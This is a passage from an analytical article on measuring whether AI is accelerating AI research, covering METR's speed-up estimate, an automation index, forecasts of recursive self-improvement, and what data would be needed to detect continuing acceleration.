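| Second gain (months) | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Third gain (months) | 12 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Gains made after one year | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Gains made after two years | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

In the three cases, a company makes between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much progress in one year as it would have at the old rate. These figures all fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a year of AECI scores, about as much data as METR had, isn't enough to distinguish the cases reliably. The differences are much larger after two years.

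METR thinks progress could accelerate further, and considers this a significant risk because it saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks. It also says its estimate might be too low, partly because there is evidence that some growth rates have recently risen again. This is the most relevant evidence for a continuing acceleration, but it is much less certain than the evidence that progress has sped up at all. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated earlier that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

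Some readers of the report have gone further. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's automation index and finds that research could plausibly be near full automation by the end of 2027. Even if that forecast is right, it doesn't cover how fast progress would be afterwards. An index of this kind cannot go above 100%, so it will stop rising at full automation, which is where the argument about an intelligence explosion begins.

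Researchers would need the AECI growth rate for several successive periods of perhaps six months to detect a continuing acceleration. They should date each model from when most employees could use it, as METR did, because a model can help with research long before its public release. They would also need to know how much computing power and how many people Anthropic used in each period. If AI did more and more of the research while the growth rate stayed at twice its earlier level, the extra work would only be making up for harder problems or other delays.

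The tests would also have to change, because benchmark scores stop measuring improvement as models approach full marks. New tests should include choosing research directions and judging results, since faster progress on checkable tasks alone might not speed up AI research.

The time between model generations would also help measure progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Because a company can train several models at the same time, these dates don't show that one round of self-improvement takes a month or two. One would have to know how much each model contributed to the next, and whether the whole process from one model to the next was getting shorter.

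Finally, METR's data come from a single company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani's report for the Associated Press, likewise relies on Anthropic's own data and interviews with its staff. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that target does not show its rate of improvement. The same measurements at OpenAI would be especially informative. If its progress sped up again as its models took over more of the research, a late start on reinforcement learning could not be the reason, because OpenAI had already made that change in 2024.
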